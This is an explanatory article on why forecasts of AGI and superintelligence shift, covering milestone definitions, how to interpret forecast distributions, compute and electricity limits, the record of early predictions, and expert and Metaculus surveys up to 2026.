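# Why forecast dates for superintelligent AI move, and how hardware and energy limits affect them

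## What do these forecasts predict?

Forecasts of superintelligence, often called "AI timelines", are estimates of when artificial intelligence will match and then surpass humans at intellectual work. Computer scientists have published such estimates since the 1960s. Today they also come from surveys of AI researchers, probabilities that members of the public enter on forecasting websites such as Metaculus, the heads of AI companies, and a few small research groups that build numerical models of AI progress. Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but many of the best-known dates are for earlier milestones.

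### The milestones

The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters differ on how much work it must do and which humans it must match. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use an economic test, which requires the system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also describe a psychological test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% on this test and GPT-5 scored 57%. A system with poor long-term memory might pass the economic test but fail the psychological one.

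The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain that hikers are climbing. Being "inside the cloud" is a clear and useful idea from the valley, but the haze thickens gradually on the slope, and nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud. Ord thinks the haze has already begun, and points to a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that current systems qualify as AGI.

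Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In their 2022 and 2023 surveys, Katja Grace and her colleagues said HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older definition, from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires only that machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues use the two definitions interchangeably, although the older one is easier to meet. Wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a middle estimate of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the automation of all occupations.

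In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues largely stopped using the term AGI and divided the path to superintelligence into stages. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company would still need people with "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has that skill, and a company would prefer it to a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. Neither definition requires any ability outside AI research.

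Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the general version. It is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the group's texts define it as only "at least as good". The group makes the definition more precise with a thought experiment in which the AI is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

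The AI Futures Project defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, measured in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. If the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median, ASI is 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 above it, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach in a normal distribution. Other writers use the word far more loosely. A post on the blog thezvi about the chances for 2027 counts both SAR and TED-AI as superintelligence, so "superintelligence in 2027" could refer to an AI that outperforms people only at AI research.

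The same forecaster can therefore give different dates for different milestones. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's even-odds date was late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland's dates were early 2032 and January 2035. They disagreed about when coding would be automated and about how long it would then take to reach TED-AI (roughly one year for Kokotajlo and three for Lifland). In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called SAR likely during 2027 but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

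A system built in a laboratory also takes time to change the wider world. After factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. Sarma and colleagues cite this precedent but warn that software spreads much faster. They argue that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

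### One forecast, several dates

Careful forecasters don't believe in a single date. They spread their belief over many years, and any one year they name is a summary of that spread. Here is an invented example, for someone forecasting some milestone at the start of 2027:

| Arrival | Chance in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 15% | 32% |
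| 2030 | 10% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% |
| 2037–2050 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The modal date, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median date, by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2031. The 90% date, by which arrival has a 90% chance, is the end of 2050. Each is a valid answer to the question "when?". They span more than two decades because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late.

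The mode is the easiest to misread. This forecaster thinks 2029 is the most likely year, but gives the milestone only about a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of it. Kokotajlo's real forecast for TED-AI in early 2026 had much the same shape. Ord reports a mode of 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval (from the 10% date to the 90% date) from 2027 to some time after 2050. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, was named after his modal year, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the time that his median had already moved to 2028. Academics may hope that people will interpret a named year as a median, but Ord suspects that most people interpret it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

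Many dates also carry a condition. When Lifland and colleagues called SAR likely in 2027, they added "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They were describing one branch of the future, the one in which neither companies nor governments hold development back. The overall chance has to include the other branch:

P(SAR in 2027) = P(SAR | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(SAR | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

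The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a SAR has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The total probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45, so a SAR that is likely without a slowdown is less likely than not overall, even though nobody has changed their mind about the technology. If a pause did come and 2027 ended without a SAR, the forecast would not count for or against the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues themselves urge an industry-wide pause, so a pause is a real possibility, and anyone judging the forecast later would have to decide how much restraint counts as "substantial".

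### Three things "moving later" can mean

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010. They did not, and his prediction missed its date whatever anyone expects now. How much a miss counts against a forecaster depends on what the date represented. A passed median or 90% date counts more than a passed mode.

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 in January 2025, and December 2030 a year later. His median moved later over that last year, but it was still roughly 40 years earlier than in 2018.

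Some revision of this kind is automatic. If 2027 and 2028 pass with no milestone and no other news, the forecaster removes those two rows from the table and rescales the rest. Half of the remaining probability then falls before early 2034, so the median moves about two years later, while the mode is still 2029. The median stays the same or moves earlier only if new evidence for an earlier date at least offsets this shift.

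A group's average forecast can also change when none of its members revise theirs. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2030, 2032 and 2040, so the group's median is 2032. If two sceptics join with medians of 2050 and 2060, the group's median moves to 2040, though no one has changed their forecast. This can happen in surveys that draw different respondents each time and on websites that people join and leave. A later survey average is therefore weak evidence that individuals are backing away from their predictions, and Moravec's missed deadline is no evidence that they are.

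### Compute, time horizons and electricity

Numerical forecasts mostly start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run AI. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large quantities. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good, which takes weeks or months for a large model. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone uses it.

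A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it handles. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would then need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Each token handled in use would take 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so after 30 trillion tokens, using the model would have taken as much compute as training it. Companies also need chips for research experiments. This R&D compute comes from the same supply used to serve customers and do the final training runs, so a company with many automated coders could still run short of it.

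FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures speed and is the figure on a chip's specification sheet. Writers often confuse the two. For example, a footnote by Sarma and colleagues gives training compute in operations per second.

Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency, and they call the product effective compute. If a company uses four times as much training compute as before and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Effective compute can therefore keep growing for a while even if the supply of chips does not.

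To turn effective compute into a date, a forecaster needs to estimate how capable an AI will be with a given amount of it. The AI Futures Project based this estimate on time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, so the model would finish roughly half of the test tasks that take a skilled person about that long. The AI itself may take much less time. A time horizon has to be stated with its success rate, since the same model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

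How well the measure carries over to ordinary work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real research than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is widening. The forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

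Chips need electricity, which also has both a rate (power, in watts) and an amount (energy, in watt-hours). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for ten hours uses 1,000 megawatt-hours. Grid connections and power stations have limits in watts, while utilities bill for watt-hours. Batteries need both figures. One rated at 100 megawatts and 400 megawatt-hours can replace a 100-megawatt supply for four hours.

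A shortage of power can delay a system without making it impossible to build. For example, a training run that needs 100 gigawatt-hours takes about six weeks at 100 megawatts. At 50 megawatts, the same chips would work at half the rate and take about twelve weeks, using the same total energy.

Forecasts have recently moved both later and earlier. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who follows the field, says they moved later again in the second half of 2025, after a rush towards early dates at the start of that year. By November 2026 the alarm had returned, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted prominent researchers who feared disaster within months. That leaves two questions. Do the dates keep moving later, in any of the senses above? When they move, are chips, electricity and other physical limits the reason?

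## What dates did early experts give?

AI forecasters have a bad reputation largely because of a few predictions from the 1950s and 1960s, a tiny sample of those made. By 2018, the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The ones people still quote came from the mathematician Alan Turing, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, the cryptologist I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and later from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

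| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computer fools an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; chatbots have done it since |
| Simon, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 (often cited as 1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
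| Good, 1962 | Machine as clever as Newton, then an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | "Ultraintelligent machine" | Probably before 2001 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | "Ultraintelligent machine" | 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | Machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
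| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers reach human level | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The "singularity" | 2045 | Still open |

### The original texts

Turing's forecast for about 2000, which people often count as a date for human-level AI, was for a much easier milestone. In his "imitation game", a questioner converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years the average questioner would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He thought this would take a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the machine then running at Manchester. He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss.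 A year later he wrote that machines would probably outstrip human powers and take control, but he expected this only "at some stage" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Simon's best-known prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the early texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon was describing anything like HLMI. Simon went on to write that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This is consistent with his claim about capability, since people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do. But it does mean that Simon, who was wrong about 1980 on either reading, wasn't predicting machines that do every job more cheaply than people,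 which the definition of HLMI requires.

Good came closest to forecasting superintelligence in the modern sense. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought "odds on". In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would match "the baby Newton and better" and science would advance explosively. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most people date to 1965, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date was about 1994.

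Good is the only forecaster in the table whose own date clearly moved later. Between 1962 and 1970, it moved from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. The two milestones aren't quite the same, but both involve machines far beyond human ability.

Minsky mostly avoided naming years. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", and he lived until 2016. In 1967 he expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation, which most readers would take to mean by the 1990s.

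The most damaging quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, and reported that colleagues thought fifteen years more realistic. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the quotation. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

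Minsky's real expectations in 1970 are harder to establish. He later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, after early optimism had become embarrassing. McCarthy's view seems to have changed too. Moravec claimed that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but by 1977 McCarthy was estimating five to 500 years.

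After about 1973, predictions of this kind became rare. The main collection of AI forecasts, assembled later, includes only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The early record is therefore a burst of optimism followed by roughly two decades in which hardly anyone published a date, rather than an unbroken series of dates that slipped year after year.

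Forecasters began giving dates again in the 1990s, based on the growth of computing power. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for thirty years, so he gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

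Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, a stricter version of the imitation game, by 2029. According to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, he also predicted in a 2005 book that the singularity, by which he means a transformation of society by machines more intelligent than people, would come by 2045. He has kept both dates, and neither forecast has failed so far. His record on smaller predictions is mixed. For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had volunteers check the predictions in his 1999 book. The volunteers rated them surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own accuracy was badly off.

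### The study of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to find out whether forecasters in general keep moving their dates for AI later. A dozen famous forecasts can't show this, so they used a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

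Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median. Some forecasters had predicted only partial AI and others superintelligence, but he left their dates uncorrected because the two groups were about the same size. Phrases such as "within thirty years" needed a judgement call, and Armstrong called the process "somewhat subjective" in his talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the midpoint rule could put someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" 50 years apart from someone who expects it "within about 100 years".

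Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about AI forecasts. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI for around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later tested the law on a cleaned-up version of the data. If the law were true, older people should predict much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

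The other theory is that forecasters always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, near enough to attract interest and far enough that nobody can prove them wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions, a little over a third, fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. They called this "weak evidence" of a preference for that range, which seems right to me.

If people always expected AI in about twenty years, the expected date would move one year later every year. The data loosely fit that pattern. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (0.13) between the year of a prediction and the wait it implied, so later forecasters were, on average, no closer to their predicted dates than earlier ones. However, most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to reveal much about a long-run trend. A constant wait can also be reasonable,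 since someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing new, will always have a median forecast about twenty years away.

The paper's best-known claim, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how the forecaster had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. The 62 predictions with that label and the 33 without it matched the paper's counts of "experts" and "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

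As a result, some people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each counted as an expert when they relied on intuition and as a non-expert when they gave a model or an argument. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong responded with a new breakdown by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
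| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". People who worked specifically on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the median date predicted since 2000 was 2033 for the AGI group and 2051 for the other researchers. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But this band is wider than the original and contains the same share of predictions, 36%, so the cluster looks weaker than it did in 2012.

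A second argument in the paper also fails. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The waits in these predictions, meaning the years between making the prediction and the date it gave, resembled those in the whole collection, so they inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains the flaw. Suppose that in 1990 one person predicted AI in ten years and another in forty. By 2012 only the first prediction had missed, so a list of missed predictions overrepresents short waits. If that list still resembles the whole collection, the old and new predictions probably came from different distributions, which undercuts the inference.

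The finding that forecasters disagreed widely still holds. Their dates were often fifty years apart and showed no sign of converging. The evidence against the Maes-Garreau law also holds, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. So does Armstrong and Sotala's general reason for distrusting such forecasts. People become good at prediction when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for any.

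### The 1972 survey and the missing sceptics

All of this evidence comes from people who chose to publish a date or were asked for one by an interviewer. The one useful check for the early decades is a 1972 poll, described in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the results and may have conducted the poll himself. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

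The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that almost every later survey had a shorter median, typically thirty to forty years. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year date has since passed. Whether the forecast was wrong depends on the milestone. If one accepts the argument in *Nature* that current systems already qualify as AGI, it was a rather good forecast.

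The survey has weaknesses. Respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, so those who would have said 35 may have rounded up. They also answered in 1972, after some fifteen years of disappointing experience, and no survey is known from the late 1950s or early 1960s, when optimism was probably at its height. Researchers may also have had reasons to sound cautious. When Michie and nine others met in Italy that June, they claimed it was "too early" to discuss the social effects of their work. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the period, argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. The same worry could have affected the poll, though there is no evidence that it did.

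Even so, the contrast with the published predictions is large. AI Impacts' cleaned-up collection has only six from before 1980, and all six forecasters expected AI sooner than the collection's median wait of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had thought alike, the chance of this would be 1.6%, the same as getting six heads in six coin tosses. So these six people were unusually optimistic, and the survey, with about ten times as many respondents, suggests that by 1972 they weren't representative of their field.

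Most early AI researchers published no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that the doubters had less reason to write one down. A few did publish cautious remarks, which are much less quotable than a promise of human-level AI in eight years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected no spectacular results from attempts to simulate the brain's nerve cells in the next decade or two unless neurophysiology had a real breakthrough. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed about 15 years between the development of close human-computer partnership and machines taking over, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

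The later forecasts in the collection have a bias of their own. Of the 65 forecasts left after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, Muehlhauser traced 18 to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 to one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the data worked with MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to that group of futurists. People with different contacts, such as researchers in academic machine learning, might have collected quite different dates.

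Early dates also get published more often because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers prefer alarming claims. The way researchers record predictions can favor early dates too. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

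To estimate the size of these effects, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. One survey's median was 23 years later than comparable statements, and another's was two years earlier. Its rough overall estimate was a bias of less than a decade. A separate bias also affects surveys, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI in the first place. AI Impacts (2015) put that bias at decades. Both estimates are imprecise, and the famous misses can't be excused by these biases. Adding ten years to Good's predicted date of 1978 and Simon's of 1980 gives 1988 and 1990, when no machine came close to what they had described.

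## Have surveys and forecasting sites moved later?

The dates have mostly moved earlier. In the largest series of researcher surveys, the date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier by about as much. The dates in two smaller series moved later. The table gives the median, or even-odds, date from each survey or forecast. The milestones differ so much that only dates in the same row are comparable.

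| Respondents | Milestone | Even-odds date, by year of asking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 attendees of an AGI conference | AI does Nobel-level research | 2009: 2045 | – |
| 35 attendees of another conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2011: 2050 | – |
| 170 people from four groups | HLMI (most professions) | 2012–13: 2040 | – |
| Authors at leading AI venues | HLMI (every task) | 2016: 2061; 2022: 2059; 2023: 2047; 2024: 2042 | 19 years earlier |
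| Authors at leading AI venues | All occupations automatable | 2022: 2164; 2023: 2116; 2024: 2098 | 66 years earlier |
| Some of the 2016 authors, asked twice | HLMI (every task) | 2016: 2062; 2019: 2076 | 14 years later |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | 2021: 2049; 2022: 2037; 2023: 2033; July 2026: October 2032 | About 17 years earlier |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | August 2025: 2027; July 2026: August 2028 | About a year later |
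| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2026: 2050 | – |
| The Institute's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2026: 2047 | – |

### Conference audiences, 2006–2013

The surveys before 2016 were small, and the answers depended heavily on who took part. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the field's founding workshop, asked participants how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these results and those of a 2009 survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, who questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The participants answered on paper and not anonymously, and nobody recorded the response rate.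 The median dates were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The difference in audience explains this contrast better than anything that happened in AI between 2006 and 2009. People who attend an AGI conference usually think AGI is worth working on now. Even so, many of the same people gave more guarded answers in a 2011 survey. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked them when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median of the 35 replies was 2050, and the response rate was 41%.

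Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, contacting 549 people and receiving 170 replies (31%). Their definition of HLMI covered most human professions, but not all. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean of the 50% answers was much later, 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very distant answers raised the mean. The 2040 median and the 2081 mean both leave out the seven people who answered "never".

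The 2040 median depends heavily on the 72 respondents from two AGI conferences in Oxford, whose own median was 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, with 2050 for the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that only those 29 were leading experts, and that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early.

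Müller and Bostrom also asked how long after HLMI superintelligence would arrive, which few surveys do. They defined superintelligence as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. Among the most-cited authors, the medians were lower, at 5% and 50%. Adding thirty years to that group's HLMI date of 2050 gives even odds of superintelligence by roughly 2080. The date is only approximate because medians from separate questions can't strictly be added.

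### The surveys of AI authors

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest series of surveys since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the fourth round. The team invites every author it can reach from leading publication venues. It began with two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and has used six venues since 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of those invited in 2023 took part, and the rate was somewhat higher in 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the fourth round, in December 2024, brought 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations (10%). The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

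These surveys use the stricter, every-task definition of HLMI. In the full wording, which *Forecasting AI Progress* reproduces, respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and her colleagues asked about a harder milestone than Müller and Bostrom did, so the later date in the 2016 survey (2061, compared with Müller and Bostrom's 2040) is not evidence that experts had become more pessimistic.

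Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, coming only about two years earlier. *2022 AI expert survey results* called the new forecast about eight years shorter because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had simply passed between the surveys. The remaining two years are too few to mean much, since the choice of calculation alone can shift the date by three. For the same 2016 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 and AI Impacts gives 2061.

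The date moved much earlier the following year, from 2059 to 2047. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds. The survey also expanded from two venues to six, which may have contributed. That expansion can't explain the further five-year shift in the fourth round, which drew on the same six venues.

With response rates this low, the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts compared the two groups in 2023. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond. Those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Enthusiasts are unlikely to have skewed the results much, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and just 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the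 social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues the team uses to find people to survey.

The 2042 date was also nearly two years old when it came out in September 2026. The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller but more recent poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, questioning 103 people who had contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. The median answer is therefore between late 2029 and late 2031. But AGI in this poll only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than beating people at all of them. More than half of the respondents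 thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Only 6% thought superintelligence already existed, while 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25.

Each of these polls has a new sample, but *Forecasting AI Progress* followed up in 2019 with people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for HLMI had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, a similar milestone, so a new sample alone would have suggested that opinion was stable.

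People who agree to take a survey twice may not be typical, and their second answers came well before ChatGPT. Still, this is the clearest case of expert forecasts moving later, and it makes the shift toward earlier dates since 2022 harder to interpret. The number of people publishing AI research has grown greatly, and newcomers may expect more progress than the older researchers they now outnumber. Part of the shift since 2022 may come from these new respondents, but surveys that draw a new sample each time can't show how much.

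### Tasks and occupations

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of the 2023 respondents, chosen at random, about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because the groups were random, differences between the people in them can't explain why the forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation.

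Taken literally, the two answers contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation too, and all occupations should become automatable no later than HLMI arrives. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it suspects that the definitions and how it asked the questions play a part. One plausible explanation is that people read "task" and think of translating a text or writing a program, but read "occupation" and think of a surgeon or a teacher, including the trust and responsibility the job involves. Respondents may also forget the instruction about feasibility and estimate when society would allow machines to take over the jobs.

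The gap has narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the fourth round, because the date for occupations has come forward faster. That date had probably moved later between 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reported that the median respondent to the 2016 survey expected full automation in 100 years, or about 2116. The 2022 figure was 2164. The size of the change is uncertain because the 2016 figure is a median of individual answers and the 2022 figure is a combined forecast.

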